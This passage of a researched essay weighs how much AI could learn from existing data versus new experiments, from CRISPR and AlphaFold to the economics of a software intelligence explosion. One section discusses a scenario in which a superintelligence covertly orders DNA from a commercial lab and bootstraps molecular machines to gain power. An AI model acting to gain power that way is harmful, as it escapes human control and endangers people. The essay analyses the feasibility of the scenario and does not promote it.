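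Astronomers had the main data on Mercury's orbit for 56 years before Einstein explained them. A better reasoner could probably have found general relativity sooner, but it is hard to tell how much sooner, because Einstein also relied on special relativity and the mathematics of curved space. Astronomers needed new telescopes to learn how massive stars collapse and how the universe expands, because data on Mercury could not have shown either.

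### Discoveries that nobody had put together

Amodei thinks smarter scientists could already make hundreds of new discoveries in biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from major discoveries, usually new techniques for measuring or altering living things, which occur perhaps once a year. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

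If these discoveries account for exactly half of progress and the other half does not speed up, then progress as a whole becomes

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast

Ten years would then bring 55 years' worth of progress, at the lower end of Amodei's forecast. For ten years to bring 100 years' worth, the rest of biology would have to speed up almost as much, and Amodei expects most of it to follow from the major discoveries.

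He supports the tenfold figure with three observations. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the projects were small and unpromising at first. Many discoveries could also have come years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could be adapted to edit genes.

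The history of CRISPR divides fairly clearly into analysis and experiment. In 1987 Japanese researchers reported odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. In 2005 the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica and others reported that many of the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested that bacteria kept a record of past infections. They found the matches by using a computer to search existing public databases. To confirm the idea, researchers had to infect bacteria with viruses, which they did in 2007. Further experiments showed in 2012 that researchers could direct one of the system's proteins to cut DNA at a chosen place, and in 2013 that this also worked in human cells.

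A faster reasoner might have shortened the gaps between these steps, but the steps that depended on how real cells behave would still have needed a laboratory. This example succeeded, but Amodei does not count the ideas that looked equally promising and failed, so it is hard to tell how many discoveries are waiting to be made. Researchers who make several discoveries may also owe some of them to better equipment or funding.

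Kelly's claim that no one could work out how the body functions by reading the literature also has partial exceptions. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers turn cold and numb, to thick blood and narrowed blood vessels. A separate group of papers reported that fish oil made blood thinner and vessels wider. The two groups hardly cited each other, and no one had published the idea that fish oil might help. Swanson formed this hypothesis by reading, but testing it required giving patients fish oil. A small trial three years later supported it for some patients.

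Clinical trials are slow partly for a reason that better drugs would remove. Amodei points out that most new drugs work only slightly, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. For a trial that compares two groups, a common rule of thumb is

patients in each group ≈ 16/d²

where d is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. A drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while one with d = 0.8 needs 25. Amodei notes that regulators approved vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and thinks two would have been possible.

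However, a drug's large benefit doesn't make its rare side effects easier to detect. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, researchers can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 therefore requires observing about 3,000 patients.

### Protein structures

The scenario that Kelly criticised began with a superintelligence working out how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and its folded shape largely determines what it does. Physicists had long known the relevant laws, but simulating the folding directly was too slow and inaccurate for most proteins. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's final shape. Its median score in a blind contest was 92 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is comparable with a laboratory measurement.

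AlphaFold learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. Replacing them would cost about $17 billion, at a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure. AlphaFold also used the sequences of many related proteins, which biologists had collected for other purposes. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Pairs that change together across many species therefore give clues about which parts of the chain are close together.

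AlphaFold is strong evidence that biological data hold considerably more than biologists have already found in them. But it is poor evidence that a system could have learned to predict protein structures without the experiments, because it learned from examples that laboratories had spent half a century producing. No comparable set of examples existed in 1980.

AlphaFold 2 may not have needed all of those examples. In *OpenFold* (2024), Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues trained a copy of it on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, and found that it lost little accuracy. At $100,000 each, 10,000 structures would cost $1 billion. With better analysis, biologists might have been able to stop measuring much earlier, although nobody could have known in 1995 which method would make so few structures sufficient.

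New measurements were still needed for two reasons. The contest's organisers tested the predictions against structures that laboratories had recently solved but not yet published, and without these nobody could have been sure how accurate the predictions were. A predicted shape also omits much about a protein's behaviour, such as how it moves, how strongly a drug binds to it, and how that binding affects a patient. AlphaFold has since supplied predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, so the information that is scarce now is mostly about behaviour.

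### Weather forecasts

Analysis and observation are easier to separate in weather forecasting, because forecasters can feed old observations into a modern system. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) did this for several decades of weather, using a single version of its model. When that fixed system forecasts the weather of 2010 better than the weather of 1985, the main cause must be better observations. The forecasts that ECMWF issued at the time also improved because its model and its methods of combining observations improved.

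In *Factors Influencing Skill Improvements in the ECMWF Forecasting System*, Magnusson and Källén (2013) compared the two sets of forecasts. Forecasts from the fixed system improved much less, so better models and methods contributed more than extra observations did. The balance varies by region, and satellites made a much larger difference over the southern oceans, where there are few weather stations.

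The contributions also depend on each other. Satellites measure radiation, from which forecasters have to infer temperature and humidity. For years forecasters gained little from these measurements, until they developed methods that compared the measured radiation directly with the radiation their model predicted. These methods made the observations satellites were already making more useful and gave governments a reason to launch more satellites.

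Machine-learned models show that existing weather records still contained unused information. DeepMind trained GraphCast on an archive of 39 years of reconstructed weather, and it beat ECMWF's leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. This improvement required no new instruments, but ECMWF had made the archive by combining decades of observations with a physical model, so GraphCast depended on both. It also needs an estimate of today's weather to start from, and chaos limits how long each day's measurements stay useful.

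Weather forecasting is unusually well suited to reanalysing existing data. The same physical laws govern the atmosphere every day, the archive covers thousands of storms, and forecasters find out within a week whether a new method is better.

### Designing molecular machines

The sharpest dispute about experiments concerns nanotechnology, which means building machines from individual molecules. In Yudkowsky's example of how a superintelligence could gain power quickly, the AI designs proteins, emails DNA sequences for them to a commercial laboratory, and has someone mix the resulting proteins. This produces a simple machine that builds better ones, and after a few more stages the AI has machines made of materials as strong as diamond. The dispute is over whether it could get the early designs right without repeated trials.

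*If Anyone Builds It* argues that such machines are feasible because living things already contain them. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, follows genetic instructions to assemble an enormous range of structures. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that can copy themselves in less than a day. Human designers can also change many parts of a design at once, while evolution usually has to take small steps that are each useful.

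Theory can predict much about a technology before anyone can build it. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books in the world, about 10¹⁵ bits, could fit in a cube 0.13 millimetres wide, at 100 atoms per bit. More than sixty years later, the storage element of a 2-terabyte memory card is 0.6 millimetres wide and holds about 1/57 as much. Feynman was right about the direction of progress and roughly right about the limit. But his calculation did not show how to make the card, and engineers spent those decades building prototypes and learning from their faults. Existing biology likewise shows that molecular machines are possible, but not how many trials it would take to design a new kind.

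titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) examines a real attempt to build diamond-like structures atom by atom. From the early 2000s, a group led by the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle designed tools for the job. One tool was meant to carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave them there. At this scale a tool cannot simply let go. It has to form a chemical bond with its load and then break that bond without breaking the one between the load and the surface.

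The group calculated the energy of each stage. The atoms would readily bond to the surface, but pulling the tool away with the atoms still attached required less energy than leaving them behind. In simulations, a tool tipped with germanium failed in four cases out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. In a more detailed simulation reported in a later paper, the germanium tool always worked. titotal doubts this result, because it would mean that the atoms always ended in the state with higher energy. The group's calculations also suggested that two loaded tools would stick together if they touched.

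An experiment could have settled which simulation was right. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, tried to begin such experiments but abandoned diamond after ten months. The surface was so hard to image that only one group had ever managed it, so his team could not have told whether a tool had worked. Years of calculations about diamond tools had not revealed this problem. The team switched to silicon and used a fine tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch.

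The case shows a general reason why new kinds of machine need trials. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works first time, because manufacturers have tested every component and made it behave predictably. Molecular machines have no similar catalogue of parts. The physical laws are known, but exact calculations are infeasible for all but small systems, so chemists use approximations. The most widely used is density functional theory, but common versions of it leave out the weak attraction between neighbouring molecules unless the chemist adds a correction. That attraction matters a great deal for parts that slide past or grip each other. Published measurements could help correct the approximation, but many are of different materials and some are wrong.

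Defenders of Yudkowsky's scenario have several good replies. A designer needs to find only a few molecules whose behaviour is easy to predict, rather than predict how every molecule behaves. It can simulate small building blocks very accurately, then treat them as finished components in a larger design, as electronic engineers do with transistors. It can check an approximation that takes little computation against one that takes more. People who reasoned as the sceptics do would probably have said in 2008 that predicting the shapes of natural proteins was hopeless.

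How much these replies help depends on whether errors in a design are independent. Suppose a machine has 100 parts that must all work:

- If each part works with probability 99%, the whole machine works with probability 37%.
- If each part works with probability 99.9%, the whole machine works with probability 90%.
- If the designer submits ten different designs that each have a 37% chance, and they fail independently, at least one works with probability 99%.

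A designer that cannot reach 99.9% could therefore still succeed by ordering ten designs at once. But if all ten rely on the same faulty approximation, they fail together, and the probability that at least one works stays near 37%. The designer would then have to find the shared error, and the failed machines would be its best evidence. Ordering ten designs and keeping the one that works is also an experiment, even if it takes only one round.

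Proteins are the most favourable case for the scenario, because biologists already have a large archive of their structures and laboratories can make new proteins to order within days. Diamond-like machines are a much less favourable case. titotal guesses that developing them would take at least 60 years at the present pace, if they are possible at all. That guess explicitly sets aside an intelligence explosion, so it gives little guidance about a superintelligence. If Anyone Builds It accepts that physical tests would be necessary but expects them not to hinder a superintelligence much. The answer depends on how many rounds of testing the first machine would need, which neither side estimates.

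### Testing AI systems on laws and datasets

Experiments on present AI systems can show how well they extract laws from data that are known to contain them. Planetary orbits are a natural test, because people have already done it. Kepler found from existing observations that the square of a planet's year, T², is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun, r³. A planet on a circular orbit accelerates towards the sun at

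4π²r/T²

Newton could derive the inverse-square law from Kepler's rule and the laws of motion without further measurements of the planets. Kepler's rule is T² = kr³, where T is a planet's orbital period, r is its distance from the sun and k is a constant. A planet in a circular orbit accelerates toward the sun at 4π²r/T². Substituting Kepler's rule gives 4π²/(kr²), so the acceleration falls with the square of the distance.

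Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a neural network of the type used in language models on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it briefly to predict the force on each planet, to see whether it had learned anything like Newton's law. Its predictions were wrong, and the formulas that best described them made no physical sense. The formulas also differed depending on which sample of solar systems was used.

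A network can predict a planet's orbit without representing force, by fitting an ellipse to the planet's earlier positions. This works for one planet orbiting one star but does not help with new questions, such as where a spacecraft will go after firing its engine. The data were sufficient, so the failure lay in the analysis. The result is a reason for caution about inferring understanding from accurate forecasts. It does not show that a more capable system would fail, because this network was small and was trained only to predict.

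Current language models are hard to test on famous discoveries because those discoveries are in their training data. A model that explains Mercury's orbit may simply be reproducing Einstein's explanation. Researchers can avoid this by training a model only on text from before a discovery and then giving it the evidence available at the time.

Either outcome of such a test could be misleading. Far less text survives from before 1915 than a leading model trains on, so the model might fail because its general training was weak, rather than because the discovery required more evidence. It might succeed because later knowledge leaked into its training data, for example through a modern introduction to an old book. The question itself can also give away part of the answer. Suppose physicists in 1900 had 1,000 unexplained results, and three of them pointed towards a new theory. There are about 166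 million ways to choose three results from 1,000, so an examiner who shows the model the right three gives it about 27 bits of information that the original discoverers had to find for themselves.

Reanalysing new datasets avoids the problem of memory. Kosmos, a system that Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues described in *Kosmos* (2025), takes a dataset and a broad research goal and works for up to 12 hours, alternating between analysing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses. In an average run, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. Its developers report seven discoveries, four of which they describe as new. The other three matched findings that researchers had already made but that Kosmos had not seen during its work.

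Independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and judged 79% of them accurate. Accuracy varied with the type of statement:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 86% |
| Claims from the literature | 82% |
| Interpretations that combine several findings | 58% |

Kosmos was therefore least reliable at the step that turns results into a discovery. If a conclusion depends on three statements that are each right 79% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about half the time. A scientist can check an analysis by rerunning the code, but the best check on an interpretation of how cells work is usually another experiment. A system that proposes many such interpretations may therefore increase the demand for laboratory work. These figures are for a system from 2025, and later models are considerably more capable.

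It can also be hard to tell what an AI system has contributed to a discovery. Suppose a laboratory studies an enzyme for several years and gives its unpublished findings to an AI system, which proposes what the enzyme does. The proposal rests partly on the laboratory's observations and partly on the system's analysis. To measure how much each contributed, researchers would need a full record of what the system received, and ideally a second run without the laboratory's findings.

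### Where reanalysis pays

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people forecasting what a superintelligence could achieve have thought hard about how capable AI will be but not about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes that forecasters define one technology precisely, then state what the AI workers can do, how many there are and what equipment they control. This approach can also identify fields where existing data are likely to be enough.

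The first requirement is that the rival explanations make different predictions about data already collected. Particle physics currently falls short. Amodei notes that physicists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he doubts that a superintelligence would do much better except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. A field is much more promising if it has one unexplained number and theories that each predict a definite value for it, as astronomy had with Mercury's orbit.

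The records also have to contain the information the analyst needs. Amodei once worked on methods for measuring thousands of proteins at a time, and describes the resulting data as noisy and incomplete. The data often did not show which type of cell a protein came from, where in the cell it was, or what stage of its life the cell was in. He thinks biology has plenty of data but too little that isolates one cause from thousands of others, so he expects a lot from new measuring techniques. Alzheimer's disease seems to him to be a problem of this kind.

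Reanalysis works best when the new cases resemble the old ones. Most natural proteins have relatives in existing databases, and new storms resemble earlier ones. A drug that acts in a new way, or a machine built from untested parts, falls outside the range of the data. Theory can sometimes make reliable predictions there, as when general relativity, which explained the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, correctly predicted how much the Sun bends starlight. But approximations that have worked inside the range may fail without warning outside it.

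Checking also needs to be quick and cheap, because a system that analyses old data will produce many false leads as well as true ones. Weather forecasters can test a method on thousands of past days, and structural biologists can compare a prediction with a new measurement, but researchers on ageing may have to wait decades to learn whether a treatment lengthens life. Amodei suggests that the most useful advance for them would be a reliable measure of how fast a person is ageing. Like any surrogate endpoint, that measure would need checking against final outcomes.

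Finally, a field offers more to a new analyst if few people have analysed its data before, or if they worked separately. Swanson found his link by combining findings from two groups of researchers who did not read each other's papers. AI systems can read far more widely than any person, so they may find many more such links. Large gains are less likely where thousands of specialists have already competed to analyse the same dataset, unless a new method becomes available, as happened in weather forecasting.

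Researchers can estimate how much a field could learn from its existing literature before they rely on it. They could take 200 experiments whose results are not yet public and ask an AI system to predict each outcome from the published literature. Suppose specialists predict 60% of the outcomes correctly and the system predicts 80%. The system has found information in the literature that the specialists missed, and it could help them decide which future experiments to skip. The estimate applies only to the kinds of experiments people already run. Researchers would still have to build and test a design unlike anything in the literature.

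## Whether lack of data would slow AI systems that improve AI

AI research differs from most laboratory science because its experiments are computations. To find out whether a new design improves a language model, a researcher can train one model with it and one without, then compare their losses. Nobody has to grow cells or recruit patients. AI systems that took over this work might therefore improve AI much faster than they could improve medicine, and each improvement would make them better researchers. If this feedback kept accelerating progress while the amount of computing hardware stayed nearly fixed, the result would be a *software intelligence explosion*.

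A shortage of either training data or experimental results could slow AI systems that improve AI. Training data are the examples models learn from, and they come largely from people. Experimental results show which ways of building models work, and they come largely from computers. A remedy for one shortage may therefore do nothing for the other.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

In a September 2026 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson examined whether shortages of training data could stop such an explosion. He expects them to delay it but not to stop progress from accelerating. He distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. Suppose a company is teaching a model to build financial spreadsheets and has 1,000 finished ones by junior analysts. A thousand more like them would add *quantity*. Spreadsheets by the world's best analysts would add *quality*. Screen recordings of analysts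 at work would add *coverage*, because they include steps that the finished spreadsheets don't show.

Davidson also divides future progress into three phases. In the first, companies keep scaling up their models until AI systems match people at AI research, meaning that a company would progress about as fast with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. In the second, the software intelligence explosion happens inside data centres. In the third, AI systems learn thousands of other jobs across the economy.

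He accepts that lack of data could significantly delay the first phase. The internet contains a lot of code but few records of how a good researcher decides which idea to pursue. If training on one task does little to improve performance on others, companies may have to create data separately for most parts of AI research.

Some people who follow the industry think a lack of data is already slowing AI progress. Dwarkesh Patel argues that companies need demonstrations from hundreds of experts for each skill before reinforcement learning can start to work, and cites job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files. He also notes that freely available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He thinks the gap is this small because most progress comes from better data, which rivals can copy from a model's public answers, unlike its maker's training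 techniques. The gap could also be small because rivals discover similar techniques themselves.

Experts are not always available to hire. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies. He told Transformer that his work on defending models against malicious instructions depends on specialists in attacking models, and that the supply of good ones is limited. He warns that a company that tries to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

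In the same article, Tom Reed says that much of the knowledge behind AI research exists only in people's heads, such as how to coordinate dozens of projects or run an enormous computing cluster. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, he thinks companies would need months of recordings and would fail in their first attempt to use them. He thinks many small frictions like these could add several years.

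These objections are strongest for the first phase. During the explosion, AI systems need to learn AI research, which a company can observe in its own offices and on its own computers. If its systems do part of this research badly, the company can study their mistakes and build exercises to correct them. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that coding is an exception to his argument, because the text of a program is the work itself. He also accepts that an AI company can learn from being its own customer. Research judgement is harder to teach this way, because a company may need a long and expensive training run to find out whether a decision was right.

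Davidson does not expect the quantity of data to matter much during the explosion, because software progress also reduces the data needed, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. But he accepts that a large part of the measured progress may have come from better data. If so, progress could slow when data become harder to improve.

### Techniques that nobody has written about

Language models know today's methods well because people have written so much about them. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, is the subject of millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. No such material would exist for a technique that an AI system invented last week. The system could write a paper about it, but a model that learns inefficiently needs much more than one paper. AI systems might reach human level at AI research and then fall below it, because their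 own inventions had made their training data out of date. Davidson calls the resources needed to prevent this the "paradigm tax".

If there are too few examples of a new technique for AI systems to learn it, companies could have AI systems write a large and varied collection of them. They could also develop training methods that need fewer examples, as researchers have already done on a small scale by using more computation on the same text. Either approach takes time and computing power that AI research does not currently need to spend on this problem.

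Whether progress would still accelerate depends on how the cost changes from one generation of AI to the next. Suppose that without any shortage of data, each generation would take a third less time than the one before. The table compares this with two kinds of delay, in months:

| Generation | No shortage | Every generation takes 50% longer | The delay factor itself grows by 50% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
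| 1 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 18 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 18 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 18 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 18 |

A constant handicap would make the whole process take 50% longer without stopping it from accelerating, but a growing handicap can cancel the acceleration. Davidson argues that the handicap would be roughly constant, because every new technique arrives without a large body of human explanations, and that it would disappear once AI systems learned as efficiently as people. This is plausible, though he offers no measurements. The handicap could grow if each new technique bore less resemblance to anything in the human record than the previous one did, and if models relied on that record to understand new techniques.

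### Data better than the best human work

Companies have improved their training data partly by drawing on existing human skill. They filter out bad text, pay experts to demonstrate their work, and ask models to reproduce complicated software that people have written. None of these methods supplies examples much better than the best human work. To improve beyond that level, AI systems would have to produce better examples themselves.

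One way to produce training data better than human data is to let a model think about a problem for much longer than usual, then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. The successor can then think for longer to produce still better answers. AlphaZero improved at chess similarly. Another way is to give models problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Davidson thinks both would work, but would take more effort than collecting examples of human skill. He expects a one-time slowdown when data quality passes the human level, after which progress would continue accelerating from the lower speed. He adds that data in many areas are already close to the best human standard, so if progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

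Reed objects that AI systems in a data centre would not know whether they were improving. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. Programming is among the easiest skills to check, so the problem should be worse for skills such as negotiation. He doubts that a model could tell from a written test whether its successor had become better at winning elections.

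AI research allows a better check, because a company can train a model with a proposed method and test it on problems that the method's inventor has never seen. Both this check and longer thinking take computing power, so above the human level a shortage of training data largely becomes a shortage of computing power. According to guesses reported in Transformer, companies already use about 20% of their computing power to generate data.

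Davidson would be surprised if all these difficulties together made the explosion take more than twice as long. This is his judgement rather than a result derived from a model. Even if he is right, a delay of that size could matter. An explosion that would have taken nine months would take up to 18, giving governments and companies up to nine more months to respond.

### Whether learning algorithms work outside the field that produced them

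AI systems that excelled at AI research would still lack data about most other jobs. Davidson's answer assumes that they would have invented a learning algorithm about as efficient as a person's. Critics reply that skills learned in a data centre often fail elsewhere.

He answers by distinguishing a trained model from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained to play chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can train another network to master Go if given the rules. Researchers developed the transformer for text and later used it for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved to help people survive by hunting and gathering, yet people use it to study physics.

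These examples support his claim that algorithms can transfer, but they do not show that an algorithm would stay as efficient in a new field. AlphaZero needed a perfect simulator for each new game, and transformers needed very large collections of images. Transformer cites a case study of self-driving cars by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that developers followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but needed decades rather than hours, because safety and practical limits slowed each round of learning. The examples are also successes that people remember, and nobody has counted the algorithms that worked in one field and failed in the next.

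There is also a statistical reason for caution. A method can need little data because its assumptions happen to suit its field, as the mean suits readings that follow a bell curve. An algorithm developed on programming and mathematics might rely on quick, reliable feedback, which managers and diplomats rarely get.

Davidson proposes a test for this, in which a company would develop an algorithm on some digital tasks and try it on very different ones, such as a complicated online game, specialised accounting software or a government computer system. If the algorithm learned efficiently on all of 20 new kinds of task, chosen at random, the company could be about 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 15% of tasks of that general sort. Jobs with physical risks or slow feedback are of a different sort, so the company would also need to test some of those, which Davidson expects it could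 do.

Reed makes the more basic objection that the necessary data do not exist for most jobs. The internet contains plenty of advice about raising money for a company, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing it. Learning from such text is like training a chess program on commentary without showing it any games. Learning more efficiently does not help if the necessary data are missing. He adds that some data cannot exist in advance. For example, nobody knows what customers will buy until someone offers it to them.

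Davidson answers that the data could be collected once the algorithm exists. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Reed points out that recordings would not show how customers respond to a new product, but human newcomers also lack that information and learn it on the job. Reed is therefore probably right that AI systems would have to work in the real economy before they could master most of it. How long this would take depends on how efficiently they learned, which his argument doesn't establish.

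Companies might also refuse to share their data for fear of helping competitors. Davidson thinks an AI company could offer each of them a model that nobody else could use. AI would then learn more slowly than if the companies pooled their data, but Davidson guesses that in competitive industries it would still learn most work within a year of the explosion.

Patel accepts that models can be valuable without learning efficiently, because a company can spread the cost of teaching a skill over billions of uses. He leaves open whether AI systems that learn so inefficiently could do the research needed to discover a better way to learn.

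### Experiments and researchers

The second possible shortage is of experimental results. The program, data and random numbers used in a training run determine its outcome. An ideal reasoner could therefore deduce the outcome without running anything, but real researchers have to do the run. This makes gathering data in AI research compute-limited. A laboratory that doubles its computers can run twice as many experiments in the same time, but doubling its researchers can only help it choose, design and interpret its experiments better.

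Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function:

output = [a × Kʳ + (1 − a) × Lʳ]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here output is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on computing. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily labour can replace computing. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling on output.

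With equal weights and σ = 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes

output = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

Let K, L and output all equal 1 today, and keep K fixed. Ten times as much labour gives 2/1.1, or 1.82. With unlimited labour, 1/L falls to zero and output reaches 2. Even an infinite number of researchers could no more than double the pace of progress. Other elasticities give very different results:

| Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
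|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | Unlimited |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | Unlimited |

The elasticity also helps to determine whether progress accelerates. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the growth of A, the quality of a company's algorithms, as

rate of improvement = constant × Aᵖ × (research output)ᵐ

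A low value of p means that improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better. A value of m below 1 means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Once AI systems do the research, better algorithms let the same hardware run more AI researchers, so labour grows in proportion to A.

Suppose p is 0.4 and m is 0.8. If σ is above 1, research output eventually grows in proportion to labour, and the rate of improvement becomes proportional to A to the power 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. Each doubling of A then takes 13% less time than the last, so progress accelerates. If σ is below 1, research output approaches its ceiling, and the exponent falls to p alone, which is 0.4. Each doubling then takes 52% longer than the last, so the explosion does not continue.

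### Why the estimates of substitution conflict

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. The price of computing fell over this period while wages rose. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should respond by using much more computing per researcher. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company with σ = 0.5 will use 1.4 times as much computing per researcher, and one with σ = 2.58 will use six times as much.

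They first measured computing in ordinary units and estimated σ at 2.58, which would make an explosion possible. They then assumed that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs, and counted how many such experiments a company could afford. This gave an estimate of −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

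The two estimates differ because they measure the price of computing in different units. Suppose that a unit of computation fell to a tenth of its former price while the largest training runs grew a hundredfold. An experiment of nearly the largest size would then cost ten times as much as before. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing whichever unit is used. If the price is measured per unit of computation, they were buying more of something that had become cheap, but if it is measured per experiment of nearly the largest size, they were paying for something expensive that they could not do without.

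The data are too weak to decide between these readings. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing by company and year, so they set it at a third of training computing throughout, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. On this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. A later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 attributes 90% of its research and development computing to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research, but the gap is large enough to make this input very uncertain.

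### Ways to learn more from fixed computing

The case for a tight limit relies partly on evidence from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which with equal weights would cap the pace of AI progress at five or six times today's. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, gives several reasons to expect a higher limit in AI research.

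Better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same machines. If an algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level. This does not help if useful experiments have to grow as the largest models grow, which is the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen greatly over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing. Progress in algorithms did not slow as it should have if those experiments were essential.

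Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Abundant AI labour could find mistakes in an experiment before it runs, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and compare its result with all earlier results. This labour could also concentrate on improvements that need little computation, such as better instructions for an existing model or programs that let several models work together.

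Manufacturing estimates describe what happens when a factory hires more workers of the same kind, but AI systems that do research could also become cleverer and faster. Davidson mentions eight AI researchers who guessed how fast progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Their median guess was six times as fast.

These are good reasons to distrust the figure from manufacturing, but they do not give a reliable figure for AI research. Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and says that differences within this range matter little until labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000. With equal weights, however, the table shows that a thousandfold increase in labour gives a pace of 10 if the elasticity is 0.83 and 32 if it is 1. In 2025 he put the chance of a very large explosion at 10–40%, defining it as software progress within a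 year, on fixed hardware, equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training computation.

Fixed hardware might also make good ideas scarcer. Each larger generation of computers has let researchers try methods that were impractical before, and some of the easiest discoveries may have come from being first at a new scale. Researchers with fixed hardware would lose that source of discoveries. Eth and Davidson measure the returns to research as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If that number is above one, AI research can sustain its own acceleration. Their best guess from historical data was between 1 and 4, but they lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware, so the acceleration might or might not sustain itself.

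Training also takes time, and it can take months for the largest models. If a new method makes training 30 times more efficient, a company could use part of the gain to train models three times faster and the rest to make them more powerful. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

### Testing substitution directly

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill argue that further statistics on past data will add little, and that researchers should now run experiments on AI research itself. Their proposals include giving research teams different computing budgets at random and comparing what they discover. They also suggest training models with old and new methods on both old and new data, to measure how much software progress is due to better data.

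Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest varying labour as well, using AI researchers in place of people to make the experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option is to apply the doubling test to a laboratory by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

Doubling the labour may be too small a change to show what σ is. With equal weights, it would raise output by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1, and by 47% if it is 2.58, and managers could hardly tell these increases apart. With ten times the labour, output would be 1.8, 3.2 or 4.6 times as high, which an experiment might detect. Laboratories could run such an experiment with ten times as many AI researchers, though few could hire ten times as many people for it.

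### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI is already improving AI strongly enough for progress to accelerate without growth in human labour or computing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

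The estimate assumes a return to research of 1, meaning that algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, because both have roughly tripled every year. In past models, multiplying training computation by about 2.7 (the number e) added about 6.5 points, and the estimate assumes that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency would add as many. One extra point therefore has to increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

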